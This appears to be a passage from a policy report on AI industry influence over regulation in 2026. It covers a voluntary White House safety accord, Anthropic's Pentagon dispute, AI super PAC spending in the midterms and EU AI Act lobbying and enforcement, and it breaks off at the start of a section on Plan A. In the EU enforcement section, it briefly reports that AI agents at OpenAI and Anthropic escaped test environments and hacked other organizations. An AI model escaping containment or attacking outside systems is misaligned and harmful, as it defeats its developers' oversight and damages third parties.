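Voluntary promises went further on September 29, 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord's name comes from Trump's announcement that AI would officially be called "Super Intelligence". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the executives who met him.

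Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and outside audits. Legislators in California and New York had removed outside audits from their bills after companies complained. The companies later accepted a version of these audits that carries no penalties.

Trump called the voluntary accord on superintelligence "morally binding" (Webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026), but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

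The accord could help or hinder a later law. Once companies have hired auditors and set up internal controls, a legal requirement to keep them would cost little extra. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. But a legislator who doesn't want to vote on AI can say that the companies are already dealing with the problem. The auditors' first reports should help show which is more likely. If they are vague or secret, the accord will be a weak substitute for the audits in the FRONTIER Act, which at least requires a public version of each report.

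### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Four days before the signing, Anthropic, one of the six companies, lost to the government in court. It had sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such limits, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label restricts the use of a company's products in defense work, and the government usually reserves it for suppliers with ties to foreign rivals.

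The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

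Anthropic spent a record amount on lobbying, but that couldn't overcome the government's advantages. The government was the customer, and it could invoke national security, on which judges tend to defer to the executive branch. Anthropic was also easy to isolate, because OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of the breakdown.

The case shows that a determined administration can severely penalize a leading AI company, but it is much weaker evidence that the government could regulate the industry for safety. The Pentagon punished a developer for insisting on limits that the developer thought necessary, so other companies may respond by attaching fewer conditions to their products. A safety law that slowed every frontier developer would also face several rich opponents at once, and no competitor would be ready to take the business of whoever objected.

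The result still matters for plans that rely on emergency powers. Officials who wanted to stop a dangerous model might find the courts more willing to defer to them than the companies' wealth would suggest. But the president would have to want to use the power, and in this dispute the executive branch used it to resist safeguards.

### Congress before the election

By September 2026 members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI than before, but *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) warned that they might not do it quickly. Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed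 regulation.

Lobbying was only part of the reason. Members also disagreed about preemption, and an election was seven weeks away. But companies that preferred voluntary promises benefited from each month Congress failed to agree, whether or not they had caused the disagreement.

### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts switched parties. Republicans still control the outgoing Congress, which sits in a lame-duck session until the new one meets in January 2027.

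The lame-duck session gives supporters of preemption one more chance to attach it to a defense or spending bill. They probably won't succeed. Republicans hold 53 Senate seats and would need at least seven more votes to end debate, and Democrats have little reason to concede in December when they could bargain in January. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that the election result upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws. A strong safety law is also unlikely before January, since Republican leaders still control the schedule. Any bill that hasn't passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

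From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) notes that they will also be able to issue subpoenas. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over test results and internal safety assessments, which would reduce one of the industry's main advantages over legislators. A month before the midterms, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders as bracing for a Democratic Congress.

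Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks it will require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, and will preempt fewer state laws. On his early count, Democrats could have 56 senators, so they would need four Republican votes to end debate. He also expects companies to soften their opposition to avoid angering the new majority and a possible Democratic president in 2029.

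His timetable looks optimistic. A new Congress needs weeks to organize its committees, and Democrats agree more readily about restraining data centers than about how to license a model. Casey Newton, the technology journalist who writes *Platformer*, reminds Democrats that Congress spent years debating social media after 2016 without meaningfully regulating it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks that a federal standard is possible but that differing state laws will remain.

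Companies may also fight harder than they have so far. Smith reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the election. Some of the sell-off probably reflects fears about data centers rather than safety rules, but investors evidently think the new Congress could cost the industry a lot of money.

Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim's early count put House Democrats at no more than 261, so they would need at least 29 Republicans there, plus 11 in the Senate. That many Republicans might break with an unpopular president over AI, but this is too uncertain to rely on, so a frontier safety law probably needs Trump's signature.

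Hashim thinks that defeat and rising public concern could persuade Trump to sign. Democrats could also attach safety rules to a defense or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. Or he could offer to sign in exchange for preemption, giving the companies another chance at what the Senate rejected in 2025. The companies would have to accept binding federal rules in return, and how strict those rules were would depend on how badly Democrats wanted a law before the next presidential election.

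## Did the AI industry's election spending in 2026 work?

AI super PACs backed the winner in most of the races they entered in 2026 but lost most of the competitive ones. Very little of their money went to the November contests that gave Democrats control of Congress, so the results are weaker evidence about the power of AI money than either side suggests. Two networks with opposing goals did most of the spending.

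### Two networks on opposite sides

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides state laws. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used federal filings to trace $125 million in donations from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, a16z and a16z's founders. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. It copied its structure from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and has one arm for each party. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, shows $37.6 million spent on federal candidates.

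Public First formed a few months later to oppose it, and calls for stronger safeguards. Its main organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which had received $40 million from Anthropic by November. Its organizers said in June that it had raised a total of $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit does not have to name its other donors.

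Transformer reported that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's first $20 million to "influence federal elections". This restricts the network less than it might seem to, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on policy campaigns and send more of its other donors' money to super PACs. Some Anthropic employees also gave to the super PACs directly, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

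By December 1, Public First's Democratic arm had spent $18.49 million on candidates (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*) and its Republican arm $7.88 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | a16z and its founders, the Brockmans | Anthropic and some of its employees |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
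| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spent on federal candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest sum on one candidate | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |

A single total for "AI super PACs" combines both sides' spending. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives White's figure of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, but at least a third of that was not spent against regulation. White told NPR that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (WYSU, 2026). But OpenAI's president and his wife gave their own money, while Anthropic gave as a company.

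Meta runs its own committees. As of June, it had put $45 million into American Tech Excellence and $20 million into META California, according to the tracking site *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Both were dormant, and Meta had actually spent only $1.9 million, including spending by its other two committees, one for state races in Texas and one for Illinois.

The federal totals leave out most of the activity in state elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) found that groups on both sides of the AI debate were also trying to influence state races.

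### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive fight between the networks was over one congressional seat in Manhattan. Its longtime representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the June primary would effectively choose his successor. The candidates included Bores, the state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Newer figures put the total closer to $23 million, with about $15 million for him and $8.2 million against him. Although Bores was the target of the industry's best-known attack campaign, nearly twice as much AI money was spent supporting him as opposing him.

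In March, a Public First Action poll put Bores at 20 percent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, and two ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy. But Public First Action was supporting Bores, and a one-point lead in a crowded field means little. By the time of the poll, Leading the Future had already spent $1.95 million on attack ads, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

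Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores.

Leading the Future reacted quietly. Its statement that night did not name Bores and supported "strong and smart guardrails", according to a press report reposted by the advocacy group Encode. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the network might have done better to back Bores, because Lasher supports a moratorium on data centers and Bores does not. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A week later, Public First's organizers said their fundraising reflected a backlash against attacks on candidates who favor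 regulation.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks had fallen short. He said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Public First had wanted to say it elected a champion of AI regulation, and that Leading the Future had removed one supporter of regulation but got another.

The race is a poor test of whether AI money can beat a candidate, because Lasher was already the favorite and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support him. Rogelberg counts $19 million in total from the AI safety groups that backed Bores. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's attack ads totaled about $18 million, so the two sides spent nearly the same amount. Bores might have lost by a similar margin if neither AI network had taken part.

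### The general election

After New York, the networks cut their spending. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only $8.5 million on the general election by late October. Most of the general election money went to safe seats. The article found that contested general election races had received just 5 percent of the networks' direct spending.

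Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis. Lack of money therefore doesn't explain the retreat. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was becoming. The groups may also have expected a Democratic victory and decided not to anger the next majority by spending against its candidates.

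The one large exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Published figures for the network's spending on Graham range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because some reports arrived late.

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers twelve competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election. AI groups spent money in nine of them, some of it during the primaries.

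| Race | AI group and amount | Position | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1 million or more | For Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 | For Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
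| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back, $977,000 | For Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
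| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group. Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back both favor stronger regulation.

Every backed candidate in the table who lost was a Republican, in a year when Democrats took both chambers. Ricketts was the only Republican in the table who won. Public First's candidate in Alabama and Leading the Future's in South Carolina both lost, so a group's position on AI regulation seems to have mattered much less than the party of the candidate it backed. Democrats also took Senate seats in Ohio and Texas, where White reports plenty of cryptocurrency money but no AI money.

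Public First nonetheless called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His comment is more interesting because OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors.

### Why win rates mislead

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters, according to a CNBC article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had won ten of its eleven races. But most of these candidates would probably have won anyway. Kovacevich points out that AI groups usually support incumbents, who rarely lose.

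White's tracker sorts races by how uncertain they were, using ratings that the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, published in late October. *Election results* counts a race as competitive if Cook rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party. It puts races that Cook rated likely or solid for one party in separate groups.

Separating competitive races from those with a clear favorite can greatly change how successful the spending looks. Fairshake's spokesman said the cryptocurrency network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

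Much of White's analysis combines cryptocurrency and AI groups, so its combined figures are a poor guide to what the AI groups did. Of the $250 million in her headline, about $170 million came from cryptocurrency groups, leaving about $80 million for AI, which matches her separate AI total of $79 million. AI groups also mostly avoided competitive general election races. White found that nearly three-quarters of general election money went to such races, but $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in Ohio alone.

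A count of races won also gives a small donation the same weight as a huge one. Public First won ten of its first eleven races, but 57 percent of what its two party arms spent during the whole election cycle went to the race it lost.

Another problem is that the tracker, Citation Needed's *Elections*, treats a group's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. Bores's defeat therefore counts as a success for Leading the Future, though the winner had co-sponsored the same law. A better measure would compare the new member's likely votes with those of the person who would otherwise have held the seat. Nobody can observe how that other person would have voted, but in Manhattan the difference on AI safety looks small.

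White's sorting also has a weakness, because it relies on general election ratings, and a seat that is safe in November may have had a close primary. Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to candidates in three districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa that Fox News described as reliably Republican. Fox thought outside money could decide their primaries. President Trump had endorsed two of the three candidates, though, and that probably helped them more than the ads did. The Montana seat was not safe in November, since White still listed it as too close to call the morning after the election.

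### What voters thought about AI

Most Americans were worried about AI by the election. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

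These questions measure what people think when a pollster brings up AI, not what decides their vote. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about human survival and still choose a senator based on grocery prices. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but ranked 29th out of 39. That was before the summer, and AI may have climbed further by November.

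The campaign ads are evidence that few voters were choosing candidates based on AI policy. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the AI networks' ads often did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also tailored their ads to each party's voters. Fortune (2026) found that in the March primaries in Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups mostly ran ads promising to fight the Trump administration. A candidate who wins on such ads has no mandate from voters for either side's AI policy.

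Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, as Stan reports, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits anger over them with helping Democrats win. A ballot measure is better evidence of what voters think than a candidate's victory because it covers a single issue. Still, the places that held these votes were probably the ones where opposition was strongest, and people may object to a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, so a vote against one does not imply support for testing frontier models.

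The data center vote may have helped safety legislation indirectly. Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to seem more supportive of AI regulation. A politician who attacks AI companies over electricity bills has less to lose by voting to audit those companies. But she could also vote for a data center moratorium, tell voters she had stood up to the industry, and do nothing about frontier safety.

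How much AI contributed to the Democratic victory is uncertain. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and it loses more when the president is unpopular. To separate the effect of AI from that of the economy, a researcher would need to survey the same voters about both issues before and after the campaign, or compare similar districts with and without a planned data center.

### Did the money fail?

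If the aim was to win contested seats in November, Leading the Future failed. The candidate it spent the most on in the general election lost, and the party most likely to pass a federal law overriding state laws lost both chambers. But the group spent heavily on only one general election race, so the loss may show only that AI money can't save a Republican in a Democratic year, which few people would have expected it to do.

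The network may have had a less ambitious aim. Sledge suggests that supporting candidates in safe seats could be a way "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can sometimes stop a bill. Leading the Future spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who was never likely to lose in November, so his victory isn't evidence that the money worked. A better test will be whether he and other safe-seat members the network supported try to weaken the next frontier AI bill more than colleagues from similar districts who received nothing.

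Even that comparison could mislead, because groups usually support people who already agree with them. Public First spent nearly $1 million on Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who is now one of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act. The money may have won her support for the bill, but it is at least as likely that Public First chose her because she already cared about AI safety, and that the money then helped her keep her seat. If she would otherwise have lost, the difference hardly matters to the bill's supporters, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many other Republicans the same money could persuade.

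The case that the spending worked is stronger for primaries, where fewer people vote and party labels don't help voters choose. Suppose 60,000 people vote in a primary and the top two candidates finish 2,000 votes apart. Ads that moved one voter in fifty from the winner to the runner-up would change the result. The same ads would not change the result of a general election that one party always wins by 20 points. Most of the networks' primary money went to races whose outcome was in doubt, according to Sledge, though the Bores race accounts for much of it.

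The high win rates can't confirm this, because so many of the winners were already favorites. Polls taken just before and after a large ad campaign would help, especially in primaries with no incumbent and no Trump endorsement, as would a comparison with similar primaries where the networks didn't spend. If the candidates they backed gained no more than others did, the primary record would mostly reflect skill at picking winners.

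The money may also deter legislators from proposing strict rules, though this possibility is the hardest to test. Leading the Future's spending fits this idea, since virtually all the money it spent opposing candidates went against Bores. Kovacevich interprets the campaign partly as a warning to other politicians who push for regulation without the industry's input. The warning could work even if the spending had no effect on the Manhattan result, as long as ambitious legislators believed it had.

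Public First sent the opposite signal by spending almost twice as much to defend Bores. A state legislator considering a safety bill now knows that she might face millions of dollars in attacks, but also that someone might pay to answer them. She will probably give more weight to the threat if she doubts that Public First would do for an unknown legislator what it did for Bores, and it is unlikely to spend $15 million on many candidates.

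Events since June suggest that the spending did not strongly deter legislators. Illinois's governor signed an audit law a month after Bores lost, and by December members of Congress were discussing stricter frontier AI bills than they had in the summer. But outsiders can't see what legislators dropped before they released a draft.

State legislatures could provide better evidence in 2027. Bores was exposed to a national super PAC because he ran for Congress, so the threat should weigh most on state legislators who hope to do the same. If they start avoiding frontier AI bills while colleagues with no such plans keep sponsoring them, deterrence would be the most likely explanation. Early drafts of bills would also be useful evidence, particularly if they showed that a sponsor cut a provision soon after a super PAC announced plans to spend in her state. If legislators with congressional ambitions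 instead compete to sponsor AI bills, the attack on Bores will have failed to deter them. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, enough to repeat that attack twice.

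## Do companies have less influence over AI rules in Europe?

AI companies have won delays and exemptions in Europe too, but they have not stopped the European Union from adopting binding rules for frontier models. The EU's AI Act lets regulators take a model off the market, which California's and New York's laws do not. Europe has a public register of lobbyists and no super PACs, so it offers some evidence of how much influence companies keep when election money matters less.

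### Who should bear the duties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on how people use AI. It put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Legislators began adding these rules in 2022. Companies then lobbied over whether the duties should fall on the developer of a model or on the businesses that build products with it.

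Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted most of the duties to fall on whoever used a model for something risky. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, according to documents that TIME magazine obtained. This was a reasonable objection to treating every use of a model as dangerous, but a bank that rents a model can't inspect its training and can't test it for dangerous abilities as well as the developer can. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to give model developers duties of their own, though fewer than it wanted for high-risk systems.

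That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had Mistral AI and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that their governments hoped would compete with American ones. Both companies had lobbied against the model rules, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral. France bans corporate donations to parties and candidates, so Mistral could not have won its government's support that way, but the government already wanted the company to succeed.

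The three governments lost on the main point. The December 2023 deal requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models, which the act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Pressure from the three governments may have helped limit these heavier duties to a few models, but negotiators were already discussing separate tiers. Developers that release their models openly got a partial exemption, which suited Mistral and Meta.

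The act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties start at different times, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

### The Code of Practice

The act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice fills in the details. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand people and organizations took part. Model developers also got their own workshops with the experts. The code came out in July 2025, about two months late.

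Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognized way to show that it obeys the act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and show in other ways that it does.

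The code requires more of its signatories than companies accepted in American states. They must bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Those exceptions could be large. Even so, several frontier companies agreed to outside evaluation in Europe only weeks before California legislators removed outside audits from SB 53 after industry complaints.

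### What the digital omnibus delayed

In October 2025 the Commission said it was not considering a pause in the AI rules, Euronews (2025) reported. The next month it proposed delaying some of them as part of the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify EU digital law. The Council, where national governments vote, gave final approval to the AI part on June 29, 2026. That part took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before many of the rules for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

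*How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposal with companies' position papers. The table adds what legislators finally adopted.

| What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after technical standards or guidance are ready (the trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope) | A delay to as late as December 2027, depending on the standards | Fixed dates: December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products |
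| Stop registering systems that a company has judged not to be high-risk (the trade group Dot Europe) | No registration for these systems | Registration stays |
| Pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole act (Meta) | No general pause | Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule |

The evidence that registration survived comes from AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), a weaker source than the others. It also reports that consumer groups thought the deal weakened key protections, while CCIA and DigitalEurope called it a missed opportunity. ECNL, a civil society group that opposed the changes, also says in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that negotiators rejected some of the most dangerous ones.

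Industry mainly gained time, mostly for uses of AI rather than frontier models. Companies that sell hiring software got 16 more months to comply, but frontier developers got no such delay because the omnibus did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and legislators even expanded its job to cover more of the products that model developers build themselves.

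Lobbying probably contributed to the delay, but the matching requests don't prove it, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and national leaders had been calling for simpler rules since 2024. Companies did have much better access than civil society groups to the people writing the proposal. At five Commission workshops on how the rules worked in practice, 114 of the 138 participants came from companies and nine from civil society groups, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

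### What the lobbying register reveals

Declared spending on EU lobbying has grown quickly. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) puts the whole digital industry's total at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. LobbyControl's 2026 figure of €73 million is lower because it counts only the 23 biggest technology companies and associations. Meta declares at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Microsoft spends nearly as much in Brussels as the $9.36 million it reported in Washington for 2025. All these figures cover every subject the companies lobby on, from AI to competition law.

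The figures come from the EU Transparency Register, which is voluntary and carries no fines for false entries. Companies declare their spending in bands, and LobbyControl uses the bottom of each band. The register also counts more indirect work as lobbying than American law does, so comparisons between Brussels and Washington are rough.

In 2025, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspicious entries in the register, which led to corrections worth €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was spending that companies had failed to declare. The rest came from lowering or deleting entries that were too high. LobbyControl thinks many companies declare too little, but the groups chose which entries to challenge, so the corrections don't show which error is more common across the register.

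Meeting records reveal more than the spending totals. According to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), AI was the subject technology companies lobbied on most in the first half of 2025, and the largest companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day. American quarterly lobbying reports don't list individual meetings, so nobody could make the same count in Washington.

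Meeting records can also be misleading. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Meta had met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times since the 2024 election, compared with once in the previous five-year term. Some of that increase is probably real, since the far right won more seats and many of its members support looser digital rules. But in late 2023 Parliament began requiring all members to publish meetings with lobbyists, so earlier meetings may have gone unrecorded.

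### Pressure from the US government

Companies can also ask the US government to pressure Europe. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt EU regulation discriminated against it. LobbyControl reports that a week later Mark Zuckerberg urged US senators to push back against European digital laws.

The clearest example of this pressure comes from competition law. In March 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, postponed a €1 billion fine against Google, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The Commission announced an €890 million fine in July, apparently in the same case. Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The threat of retaliation seems to have delayed the fine by a few months but not prevented it.

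Trump has his own reasons for fighting with Europe over trade, so company requests explain only part of this pressure. But the same threat applies to the AI Act, because most of the developers the Commission might fine are American. European limits on political money would do little to reduce the threat, because a company that gains influence in Washington through donations can use it against an EU rule. None of those donations will appear in the EU register.

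### How the Commission has used its powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $6 billion, while New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

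Access to models used to depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, for example, offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission can now require access and can fine a company just for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice".

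By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

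In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The European Commission said only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

An investigation could depend on an exemption for research. Both hacks happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the act doesn't apply. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU could withdraw a dangerous product but might have little power over the experiments used to develop it, even though a model can do serious damage before its developer releases it.

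The AI Office also has few people for the work. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Companies that failed to weaken the law could still benefit if the office has too few staff to investigate several of them at once.

### What Europe suggests about money and disclosure

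Europe's experience suggests that companies would still have a lot of influence if super PACs were banned. The French government backed Mistral even though the company could not make political donations, and the omnibus gave trade groups much of the delay they wanted. Companies had expertise, good access to officials, and governments that cared about competing with America and China, none of which depends on election spending.

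Europe's lack of super PACs also can't explain why it passed a frontier AI law before the United States did, because the two had already diverged when the industry's main super PAC was formed in 2025. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Super PACs may well have weakened American rules since 2025.

Disclosure has had modest effects. European records let journalists and campaigners see whom companies met and compare what the companies asked for with what the Commission proposed. This may have helped opponents of the omnibus save the registration requirement, but it did not stop the delay. Better disclosure is probably worth having for the evidence, even if it does little to reduce companies' influence directly.

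Europe differs from the United States in too many other ways for one comparison to settle the question. Most frontier AI companies are American, so a strict European rule puts fewer local jobs and less tax revenue at risk. No single official can veto an EU law as a governor can veto a state bill. European election rules also vary by country, and Germany lets companies give unlimited sums to political parties.

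Britain's experience suggests that strict campaign finance rules are not enough to produce a frontier AI law. Britain limits election spending, and in 2024 its government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not passed any by the end of 2025.

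## Which safety plans depend on limiting company influence?

Plans that would hold back the leading AI developers for years depend most on limiting those companies' influence. A disclosure law places little burden on a company, so it can pass despite a good deal of lobbying. The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to fight Plan A, its proposal for a US-China slowdown, which would take away most of their advantage over competitors.

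### How Plan A would work

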